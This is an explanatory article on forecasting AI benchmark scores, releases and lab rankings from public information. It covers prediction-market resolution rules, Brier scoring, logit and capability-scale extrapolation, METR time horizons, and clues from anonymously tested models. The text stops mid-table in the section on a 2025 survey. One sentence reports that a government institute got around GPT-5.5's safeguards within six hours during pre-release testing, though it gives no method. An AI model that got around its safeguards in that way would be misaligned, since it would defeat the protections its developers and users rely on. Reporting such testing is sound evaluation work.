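# Forecasting AI Milestones from Public Information Alone

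## What counts as forecasting a lab's result from outside?

Forecasting AI milestones from public information means predicting what an AI lab will achieve or release next without seeing its unreleased work. The labs are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models and choose when to announce them. The forecasters include academics, hobbyists, analysts and traders. They work from published papers, test scores, statements by company staff and betting prices on the same events. Some answer surveys, while others post probabilities on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, or buy contracts on future events on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket.

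When outsiders forecast a lab's next result, such as a model's score in mathematics, a few engineers at the lab may already know it. Any judgement of how well outsiders forecast therefore depends on who counts as an outsider and what exactly they are trying to predict.

### Outsiders, insiders and the people between

Here, an outsider is a forecaster with no access to a lab's unreleased models, results or plans, while an insider has such access through employment, a contract or pre-release testing. A milestone is a checkable AI result: a competition medal, a release by a stated date, or a score on a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models.

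The exchanges need their own definition because they have to decide who may trade. Kalshi's *Source Agency Trading Prohibitions* exclude employees of the "source agency" (the body whose records settle the contract), anyone with material non-public information about it, and anyone able to influence the outcome. Employment is a poor guide in AI because the source agency is not always the lab. For a bet on whether OpenAI will release a model by some date, Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* terms make OpenAI the source agency, so its staff may not trade. For a bet on which model leads a public leaderboard, the source agency under Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* terms is the leaderboard's operator. A Google engineer who knows that a strong model is about to appear there does not work for the operator, so only the clauses on information and influence exclude her. Whether someone counts as an outsider therefore depends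 on what they know, which is harder to check than where they work.

Some people are insiders by the definition above but have only partial access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release, as do private evaluators. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, but could not properly test the configuration that OpenAI finally launched. A tester in that position knows a good deal about what the model can do, but perhaps little about the form in which the public will get it. A contractor who writes practice problems or grades answers may see even less.

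Journalists with sources have inside information at second hand, and it can become outdated. The *‘GPT-5’ directory*, an online index of writing about that model, lists a 2024 article by Hays and Rafieyan, who cited unnamed sources in the headline to report that OpenAI was expected to release GPT-5 "mid-year". GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The sources may have been wrong, or OpenAI may have changed its plans after they spoke, but a reader of the article had no way to tell. Once the article appeared, its contents were public, so a forecaster who relied on it was still an outsider.

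Inside access also extends only to a forecaster's own lab. An Anthropic researcher may know Anthropic's next model well but have only rumours about Google's, so she counts as an outsider when she forecasts Google's next release. When she forecasts which of the two labs will be ahead in December, she is partly an insider and partly an outsider.

Surveys are even harder to classify. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose respondents came mainly through posts on X and a monthly newsletter by AI Digest, a group that runs such surveys. This method of recruitment did not in itself exclude lab employees. Most respondents probably had only public information, but "outside forecast" describes their collective answer less accurately than it would if the survey had excluded lab staff.

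### Four kinds of question

Most questions about AI milestones are about a score by a date, the crossing of a threshold, a release date, or a ranking of labs. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* includes a score question about the best performance by 31 December 2025 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites forecasts of benchmark scores for the following year. The answer to a score question is a number, so a forecast can be slightly or badly wrong.

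A threshold question asks whether a result will pass one point on the same scale. For example, a question listed beside Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) asked whether an AI would exceed 85% on FrontierMath before 2026. Forecasters gave this a 14% chance. The question would have resolved to "no" whether the best score was 20% or 84%.

Release dates can be ambiguous because a model can be public in several senses. On Metaculus, H559 (2023) asked *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* and lbiii (2024) asked *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* Both questions settled at the same hour on 7 August 2025, so the distinction made no difference. It did for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Google announced that model on 28 October 2026, as PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reported, and the commentator thezvi complained in *AI #192*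 that nobody could use it yet. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup by a small technical site, gives the release date as 10 November, thirteen days after the announcement. A forecast of "by the end of October" would therefore have been right about the announcement but wrong about the release.

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide how a question settles, including what counts as a release. Kalshi does not count a closed beta, but does count a model that only some paying members can use. Polymarket's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?* accepts an open beta or an open waiting list. It also defines GPT-6 as either a product with that name or one that people recognise as GPT-5's successor in the way that GPT-4 succeeded GPT-3.

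Ranking questions ask which lab or model will be ahead, and most rely on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard (LMArena). Visitors to that site see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical method similar to chess ratings turns the votes into scores. Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?*, a contract listed in a trading app, at one point had Anthropic's Claude at 51%, Google's Gemini at 26% and OpenAI's ChatGPT at 15%. The contract's tie-break rules can decide the result, because the leaderboard's main ranking puts models level when the votes cannot separate them. In a tie, the higher score wins, then the larger number of votes, then the earlier release. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* breaks any remaining tie alphabetically, so Google would beat xAI.

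The result also depends on when the leaderboard is checked. One Kalshi contract pays if a lab holds first place on any day before the deadline, whereas the Kalshi contract on the top model uses only the ranking at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time on a single date. The same model could meet the first condition but not the second. For score thresholds on this leaderboard, the version of the score also matters. Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* specifies the score without "style control", a correction for features such as length and formatting, because the site publishes scores with and without it and they differ.

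### Reading a forecast and scoring it

When many people answer the same question, the usual summary is the median, the middle answer when all are sorted. Suppose five forecasters give an event probabilities of 5%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 90%. If the highest forecast rises from 90% to 99%, the median stays at 30%, while the mean rises from 37% to 38.8%.

A single best guess for a number or date does not show how unsure the forecaster is. An 80% interval does, by giving a range that the forecaster expects to contain the true value four times in five. Not all published ranges are 80% intervals, so a reader needs to know how much probability a range is meant to contain. For example, in October 2025 sixteen Metaculus forecasters answering *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (exmateriae, 2025) had a combined estimate of 9 March 2027, which Metaculus showed with a range from 26 September 2026 to 15 December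 2027. PYMNTS was already describing GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's flagship by late October 2026, so the central date was more than four months too late.

We can learn little about the forecasters from one miss of that kind. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, can only be measured over many forecasts. About seven in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% will happen, and about eight in ten of her 80% intervals will contain the answer. Checking this takes many questions. Among 20 independent events that each have a true chance of 70%, luck alone typically moves the observed share by about ten percentage points, so we could barely distinguish her from a forecaster whose 70% forecasts come true only 60% of the time. Reducing that variation to five points takes about 84 questions. AI questions are also rarely independent, since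 one strong model can settle a dozen of them at once.

A market price gives a probability more directly. Kalshi's contracts pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks the chance is 75% would buy at 68 cents because she expects 75 cents back on average, while someone who thinks it is 60% would sell. Their trades push the price towards a figure that balances their views. The Brazilian newspaper Lance! interprets a price of $0.68 as a chance of about 68% in *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026), its guide to the contract on the best AI at the end of that year. It cautions that buying prices, selling prices and the displayed probability differ in practice.

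The Brier score is the common way to compare forecasters on yes-or-no questions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an ongoing test of people and language models on the same questions, defines it as (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the event happens, a forecaster who said 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and one who said 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is the baseline for knowing nothing about the question.

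Squaring the error has a useful consequence: honesty pays. If a forecaster really believes that the chance is p but states f, her expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the term (f − p)², which is zero when her forecast f matches her belief p. If she believes an event is 80% likely, she expects a score of 0.16 for forecasting 80% and 0.20 for forecasting 100%. The remaining term, p(1 − p), reflects her uncertainty about the event and is largest when p is 50%. A forecaster who sticks to easy questions will therefore get better scores than an equally good one who takes hard ones, so a fair comparison requires both to answer the same questions.

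Scores also depend on the date of scoring. Until a question from a prediction market or forecasting platform settles, Karger and colleagues score each forecast provisionally by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. This is sensible for most purposes, but it would make a well-informed insider look like a bad forecaster. If she says 95% while the crowd says 30%, her provisional score is 0.42, probably worse than a coin-flipper's. It drops to 0.0025 on the day the event happens.

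### Existence, publication, resolution

For a question like "will a model reach this score by December?" to resolve yes, the result usually has to exist by the date, the lab has to publish it in time, and the question's rules have to count it. Only the first condition is about technology. This breakdown is an aid to reasoning, not a published model, and the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose an outsider gives an 80% chance that some lab's model reaches the score by the deadline, a 70% chance that the lab publishes the result in time if it exists, and a 90% chance that the rules count the published result. The chance of a "yes" is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%, compared with the 80% the outsider would have given by considering only the technology.

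Suppose an insider learns the outcome of one of these steps for certain but shares the outsider's estimates of the rest. Her forecast rises to 0.63 if she learns that the result exists, and falls to zero if she learns that it will not exist in time. The table shows these forecasts for each step, along with her expected Brier score before she learns the outcome.

| What the insider learns | Outsider's estimate | Forecast after good news | Forecast after bad news | Expected Brier score |
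|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Whether the result will exist | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Whether the lab would publish it in time | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Whether the rules would count it | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.22 |

On these numbers, knowing about publication changes the forecast most, because the less sure the outsider is of a step, the more there is to gain from knowing its outcome. (For a step with probability q, the expected score improves by 0.504² × (1 − q)/q.) But the table assumes that the insider knows for certain whether the lab will publish. She can look up a score that already exists, but she may know only the plan for publishing it, which can slip. If good news about the plan, which she hears two times in three, raises her estimate to only 90%, and bad news lowers it to 30%, her expected score worsens to about 0.21. Knowing whether the result exists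 then helps more. Which kind of inside knowledge matters more thus depends on how firmly a lab keeps to its schedule.

Insiders have the least advantage on resolution, because everyone can read the rules. An insider who doesn't read them may even do worse than a careful outsider, as a dispute from outside AI shows. Polymarket ran a contract on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large stock of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. The company sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale on 1 June, according to *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet* (Frances, 2026). Polymarket proposed to settle the contract as "No", arguing that nobody had confirmed the sale before the deadline and citing a clarifying note it had added after the dispute began. The final ruling was still pending when Frances wrote. An employee who knew of the sale on 30 May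 could still have lost a bet on "Yes".

Many AI questions involve more than one lab. If any company's model can cross the threshold, each company has its own chain of existence, publication and resolution, and an insider sees only her own company's. That is often enough for a threshold question, since a single success settles it and she may know of one. It helps less with a ranking question, because she can know her own lab's exact score and still forecast wrongly if a rival has a better model that she has never heard of.

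## How is a forecast built from public information?

Most outside forecasts of AI results begin with trend extrapolation, in which the forecaster plots past scores against time, draws a line through them and extends it into the future. This mainly helps estimate whether any lab will have the result by the deadline. To judge whether a lab is about to publish something, forecasters also look for traces of unreleased models, such as an unnamed chatbot on a public testing site.

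### Continuing a line of scores

A straight-line forecast can predict impossible values when a score cannot exceed 100%. Suppose the best score on a hypothetical benchmark was 20% in January and 40% in July. A line through these two points reaches 100% eighteen months after July and 120% six months after that.

Forecasters avoid this by extrapolating the logit of the score. For a score s, written as a fraction between 0 and 1,

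logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)).

The fraction s / (1 − s) is the odds, the number of tasks solved for each task failed. At a score of 50% the logit is zero. It grows without limit as the score nears 100% and falls without limit as the score nears 0%, so a line on this scale can go on forever without giving an impossible score. If the logit is a today and rises by b a year, the score after t years is

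s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt)),

an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve or sigmoid. In the example, the odds rose from 1/4 to 2/3 in half a year, so the forecaster multiplies them by 8/3 for every further half-year.

| Date | Straight line | Line on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 20% | 20% |
| July, year 1 | 40% | 40% |
| January, year 2 | 60% | 64% |
| July, year 2 | 80% | 83% |
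| January, year 3 | 100% | 93% |
| July, year 3 | 120% | 97% |

The straight line and the curve give nearly the same forecasts for the first year, but they diverge near the top of the scale. For example, a model would exceed 95% by January of year 3 on the straight line but not on the curve.

The logit scale also helps when researchers replace a benchmark with a harder version. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared six models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with their scores on its successor, MMLU-Pro. The models' scores fell by roughly the same amount on the logit scale, but not on the percentage scale. A forecaster could extend the old trend to the new test by subtracting that amount, though six models are weak evidence for doing so.

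The method is weakest when a benchmark is new and models fail nearly all of it. If the best model solved one of 100 tasks in January and two in July, extending the linear trend in the logit gives a score of 50% after another 33 months. If the July model had solved three tasks, the wait would be 19 months, so one lucky answer moves the date by more than a year.

The curve may level off below 100%, because some benchmarks contain wrong answer keys that keep even a perfect model below full marks. It may also start above zero, since guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question. With a floor g and a ceiling c, the forecaster extrapolates ln((s − g) / (c − s)) instead, but the ceiling is a guess. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports growth curves fitted to record scores up to December 2025, with ceilings of 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level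 science questions. For the programming test HumanEval, the best-fitting curve levelled off at 104%, above the maximum possible score. A forecaster who trusts the 92% ceiling will give almost no chance to a score of 95% on GPQA Diamond, while one who assumes a ceiling of 100% may expect that score within months.

### Compute and a common scale

Time does not raise scores by itself. A more informative forecast would relate scores to something that does, and the obvious candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a lab spends on training a model. A common estimate is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Meta's Llama 2 7B, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, took about 8.4 × 10²² operations. The forecaster then fits

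logit(s) ≈ α + β log C

to past models, where C is compute, and reads off the score for the next, larger value of C.

Owen tried curves of this kind in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the finding as performance being moderately predictable from compute. Owen pooled public models from different developers, who get different amounts of performance from the same compute. A lab can avoid this problem by training small models with a single recipe. Outsiders usually can't, and they don't know the compute C used to train closed models such as GPT-4.

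Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to do without C. They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on a range of standard benchmarks and looked for the few underlying factors that best account for the differences between models. A single factor, close to a weighted average of all the scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. They call these factors capabilities. Within one family of models, capability rises in a straight line with log C. Across families, the score on some harder task follows

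logit(s) ≈ α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃,

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three capability values. Families may differ in how much compute they need to reach a given capability, but the step from capability to score is the same for all of them.

They tested this by fitting the equation to 47 weaker models and predicting the scores of 30 stronger ones. They also published predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model in the fit. The equation predicted scores well, even on tasks that other researchers had considered unpredictable because scores stayed near zero and then rose sharply. It also predicted GPT-4's score on AgentBench, a test of multi-step tasks, from the results of weaker models.

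Ruan and colleagues' method fills in a missing benchmark score for a model that has already been released. They needed GPT-4's scores on other benchmarks to find its capability values, so they could not have applied their method to GPT-4 before anyone outside OpenAI had tested it. For an unreleased model, the forecaster still has to guess the capability values first.

Ho and colleagues supply that missing step by following capability over time. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale with the formula

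score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D)),

where C now stands for the model's capability, D for the benchmark's difficulty and α for how sharply scores rise as models improve. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. No single benchmark has to last long, because the scale links old and new ones through the models that took both. On this scale GPT-4 stood at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best available model improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

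On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.6 and slope 3, GPT-5 would score about 54%. A year later, if progress continued at 0.55 units a year, the best model would score 86%. Ho and colleagues also found that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. The slower rate gives a forecast of 77% and the faster one 90%, and the formula can't determine which rate will hold next year.

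A small historical test extended the line from September 2024, using only data available by then. The resulting forecast was slightly too low over the following year. The date was chosen to be as unfavourable as possible, just before the arrival of reasoning models, which labs train to work through a problem at length before answering. The small error under those conditions is evidence for the method, though it comes from one test at one date.

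When Ho and colleagues left out a tenth of the scores at a time and predicted them from the rest, the formula's typical error was about ten percentage points (the mean squared error was 0.0098, and its square root is 0.099). A real forecast would probably miss by more, because forecasting models that nobody has trained yet is harder than filling gaps among existing scores. The fit also tends to overstate the difficulty of new benchmarks on which few models do well, so the forecaster will expect progress to be slower than it is.

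Simpler methods do not escape these errors. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) gives an equation for predicting GPQA Diamond from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, on the basis of 34 models:

GPQA = 0.513 × SWE-bench + 46.4.

The line's 95% prediction interval is ±16.2 points, so a model with 80% on SWE-bench should score between 71% and 104% on GPQA Diamond. Scores can't exceed 100%, which is again why the logit is useful, since it keeps forecasts below that limit. Part of the error comes from the labs' different specialities. Google's models scored on average 5.5 points above the line, and Anthropic's, which are stronger in coding, scored 6.9 below. An outsider who knows which lab is releasing a model can correct for this.

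Forecasters can also use the error size to turn a predicted score into a probability. If the predicted score is 80%, the threshold is 85%, and past errors had a standard deviation of 8.2 points (as in this regression), the chance of reaching the threshold is about 27%, assuming that errors follow a bell curve.

These methods are better for forecasting the best score by any lab than for forecasting which lab will have it. The top ten models in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of progress. With gaps that small, a ranking can depend on which lab released a model most recently.

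### A worked example: time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses a measure with no upper limit, so its trend needs no logit. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR gives each model a suite of software tasks, notes how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve for the chance of success:

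P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) identifies the use of human time as the key idea of METR's chart, since an hour of work has a meaning outside the benchmark.

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially. If it doubles every T days, a horizon of h becomes h × 2^(d/T) after d days, and the forecast depends almost entirely on T.

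METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, lists time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 164 days later, on 7 August. The increase between them is 1.83 doublings, or one every 89.4 days. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after GPT-5, on 24 November. At the same pace, its time horizon would be 214 × 2^(109/89.4), or about 498 minutes. At METR's long-run pace since 2019, one doubling every 196 days, it would be about 314 minutes.

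METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729. Both forecasts lie well inside that interval, so this outcome is not enough to choose between them, even though the slow trend came closer to the point estimate.

The starting points are uncertain as well. METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 32 to 106 minutes, and for GPT-5 it is 117 to 480. Growth from 32 to 480 minutes would mean a doubling every 42 days, while growth from 106 to 117 would mean one every three years. Those extremes overstate the uncertainty, because both models took largely the same tasks and their errors are partly correlated, but two points are still a poor basis for a growth rate.

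This calculation also relies on hindsight, because it uses January 2026 figures that nobody had in August 2025. METR later replaced some tasks and added others, taking the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and re-measured the models. A forecaster in August 2025 would have had to use the older suite, on which GPT-5 stood at only 138 minutes. The table repeats the calculation with both sets of figures.

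| | Older suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min |
| Doubling time between the two | 126 days | 89 days |
| Forecast at that pace | 251 min | 498 min |
| Forecast at the long-run pace | 203 min | 314 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, measured | 289 min | 320 min |
| 95% interval | 110–1,268 min | 170–729 min |

Which forecast looks better depends on the version of the task suite. Both forecasts were too low on the older suite, though the faster trend came closer. On the new suite, the slower trend was nearly exact and the faster one was far too high. Using seven models that METR measured on both suites, Costa estimates that a doubling on the old suite corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. A chart that mixes the two versions will therefore show a speed-up that comes partly from the change of tasks.

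The choice of trend matters far more over longer periods. METR's doubling time for models since 2024 is 89 days. If Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon grew at that rate for a year, it would reach about 93 hours, compared with 19 hours at the long-run rate. Waiting a year might not show which trend was right, because a 93-hour horizon would be well beyond what METR's task suite can measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest.

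A METR researcher describes encountering this problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. When she made her forecasts for 2026, the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

Others expect the fast trend to end. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data and projects that growth will level off soon. The argument is that reasoning models produced most of the gains of the previous two years, so continued growth needs another breakthrough of similar size. The S-curve fit the existing data better than the exponential version of the same model, but this is weak evidence about the future because the two curves look much alike until the S-curve bends. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong,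 predicts a milder slowdown from a similar premise. It estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of the labs' compute. Presumably labs can expand one kind of training very quickly only while it uses a small share of their compute.

A forecaster can look for support in other trends. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that agreement between separate trends, such as those in compute, benchmark scores and time horizons, should increase confidence. But these trends are related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent trends would be. Ho and colleagues' capability scale accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's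 time horizons, and both draw on many of the same models from the same few labs. An obstacle at those labs would slow all of the trends at once.

Every chart of this kind also assumes that the usual delay between finishing a model and releasing it will stay the same. The points are plotted at the models' release dates, so the line shows when the public will see a result. If labs started holding models back for longer, published scores would fall below the line even if the technology kept improving at the same pace.

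### Traces of unreleased models

A trend can't show what a particular lab will do next month, so outsiders watch for signs of a model before its announcement, often on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Gizmodo's *Everything we know about the mysterious new gpt2 chatbot* explains that the operators let developers test unreleased models there under invented names.

In late April 2024 an entry called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared and performed well enough that people suspected a major lab had built it. The Decoder's *Is OpenAI testing GPT-4.5?* (2024) reported signs that its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces for the model, resembled OpenAI's. Its replies also described it as ChatGPT and "based on GPT-4", though models' descriptions of themselves are often wrong. The software developer Willison (2024) discussed whether it was GPT-4.5 and thought the improvement too small for GPT-5. According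 to Axios' *Magical mystery chatbot is likely from OpenAI* (2024), the entry disappeared on 30 April, and a day later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at Harvard that it was not GPT-4.5.

The best evidence that gpt2-chatbot came from OpenAI was an error message that accidentally revealed the link. On 7 May, someone noticed that the message the site returns when a user sends too many requests contained details of OpenAI's own platform (Willison, 2024, *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*). OpenAI released GPT-4o six days later, and Ars Technica reported that gpt2-chatbot and two later entries with similar names had been test versions of it.

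An attentive outsider could be fairly sure by the end of April that a strong new model existed, and by 7 May that it was OpenAI's, but she could not learn its name or release date from the trace. If she had bet on "GPT-4.5 by the end of May", she would have been right about the model but lost the bet, because OpenAI later gave that name to a different model. The trace was evidence that the model existed and, more loosely, evidence about its publication, but the bet would have been resolved by the name and the deadline.

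It was also hard to tell how good the model was. Users shared impressive examples, such as a near-perfect copy of a mobile game, and Willison complained to Ars Technica about "non-scientific 'vibe checks'". Arena's rating formula shows why a few conversations are not enough. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected share of the votes between them is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 50 points, which could easily change the order at the top of the leaderboard, gives an expected share of about 57%. Distinguishing that from an even match at the usual 95% confidence level takes nearly 200 direct comparisons. This matters to anyone trading contracts that settle on Arena rankings, because an anonymous entry can cause excitement long before there are enough public votes to place it.

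A trace can point to the wrong lab. On 11 March 2026, a model called Hunter Alpha appeared without a maker's name on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Many users took it for DeepSeek V4, the awaited next model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. According to The Telegraph India's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*, they thought so because it could take in a million tokens at once, as local media expected of V4, and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, as DeepSeek's own chatbot did. A week later, the phone and car maker Xiaomi said Hunter Alpha was an early test build of its MiMo-V2-Pro.

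Not everyone mistook the model for DeepSeek V4. TVN24's *Potężny model wywołał poruszenie. Zagadka dla branży*, a Polish report based on Reuters, quotes one engineer who thought the model's reasoning style was the strongest sign of its origin because such a style is hard to hide. Another, Umur Ozkul, analysed its token handling and architecture and concluded that it was probably not DeepSeek V4. The head of Xiaomi's model team had previously worked at DeepSeek, which may explain the resemblance.

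The mistake was to ask only whether the clues fitted DeepSeek, and not whether they fitted other labs less well. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 40% probability that the model is DeepSeek's. She thinks clues like these would turn up 80% of the time if it were, and 40% of the time if it were another lab's. Her probability should rise to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.24), or 57%. That is enough to justify paying attention, but it is a weak basis for predicting DeepSeek's next release date.

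Anonymous tests seem to mean that an announcement is close. Hunter Alpha's maker came forward after seven days, and the Chinese lab Zhipu claimed another OpenRouter entry, Pony Alpha, after five. In the previous section's invented example, an outsider gave a 70% chance that a lab would publish its result in time. If such a trace raises that to 90%, her overall forecast goes from 50% to 65%. But in most of the known cases, a company came forward. 凤凰网's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), a Chinese overview of such tests, traces several entries from that year to their makers, partly through notes that OpenRouter later added to the models' pages. A model that a lab tested and then abandoned would have no such note. The article also describes Ox Alpha, which still had no confirmed maker four days after it appeared on 20 August, despite a popular theory that it was Zhipu's.

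Other traces are evidence about different steps. If the name of an unknown model appears in the code of a lab's app, the lab is probably preparing to publish, although developers also leave in names for products that never launch or are renamed at the last minute. Satellite pictures of data centres and applications for building or power permits are only indirect evidence about whether a model will exist. They can show that a company will have the compute for a larger model next year, but not what it will train there or whether the training will work, and the company may well use the capacity to serve existing customers.

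Press leaks can cover both whether a model exists and when it will be released. A report that a model exists stays true, but a reported release date can become outdated, as may have happened with the 2024 article on GPT-5. Sometimes the lab itself discloses that a model exists. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 disclosed an internal model stronger than the company's best public one. Outsiders then no longer had to infer from a trend whether Anthropic had a better model, but they still had to guess whether the public would ever get to use it.

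## How accurate have outside forecasts of benchmark scores been?

In 2022, forecasters badly underestimated how fast AI benchmark scores would rise. A different group came close on most tests when forecasting scores for 2025. Experts' forecasts for 2026 have already proved too low on at least one test. The groups and time spans differ so much that a more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily mean outsiders are getting better at forecasting.

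### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 participants forecast threats to humanity, including those from AI, and tried to persuade one another. The participants were 80 domain experts and 89 superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled.

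Four of the questions concerned AI results that came out far better than most participants expected. Three were scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), QuALITY (reading comprehension on long passages) and MMLU. The fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

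| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same advances in language models raised scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, so anyone who failed to foresee those advances was likely to be wrong on all four questions. The tournament is therefore evidence of one large surprise rather than four. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' probabilities, and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'.

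The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, perhaps because they expected fast technical progress in general rather than because they knew more about AI. They also expected more progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. This explanation is weaker because the tournament's AI and climate specialists were presumably different people.

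Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

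This overall result doesn't show whether continuing a trend would have beaten the participants on AI questions alone. Many of the 38 questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. But a no-change forecast would have been very inaccurate on MATH.

### One year ahead

The next large test was shorter and more specific. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes AI Digest's survey of 421 people, who forecast the best scores AI would reach on five benchmarks by the end of 2025, along with the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025.

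These respondents expected much faster progress than most people do. According to Epoch AI, half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Nearly three-quarters claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less.

RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems. The starting code scores 0 and a strong expert solution scores 1, so a score above 1 is possible. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld tests the use of ordinary computer programs. SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, described earlier, test software repair and hard mathematics.

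The starting values in the table are from before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December. In the fifth column, 1 means the gain was exactly as large as the median respondent expected. The last column shows how many of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain | 80% intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
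| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 | 87.0% |
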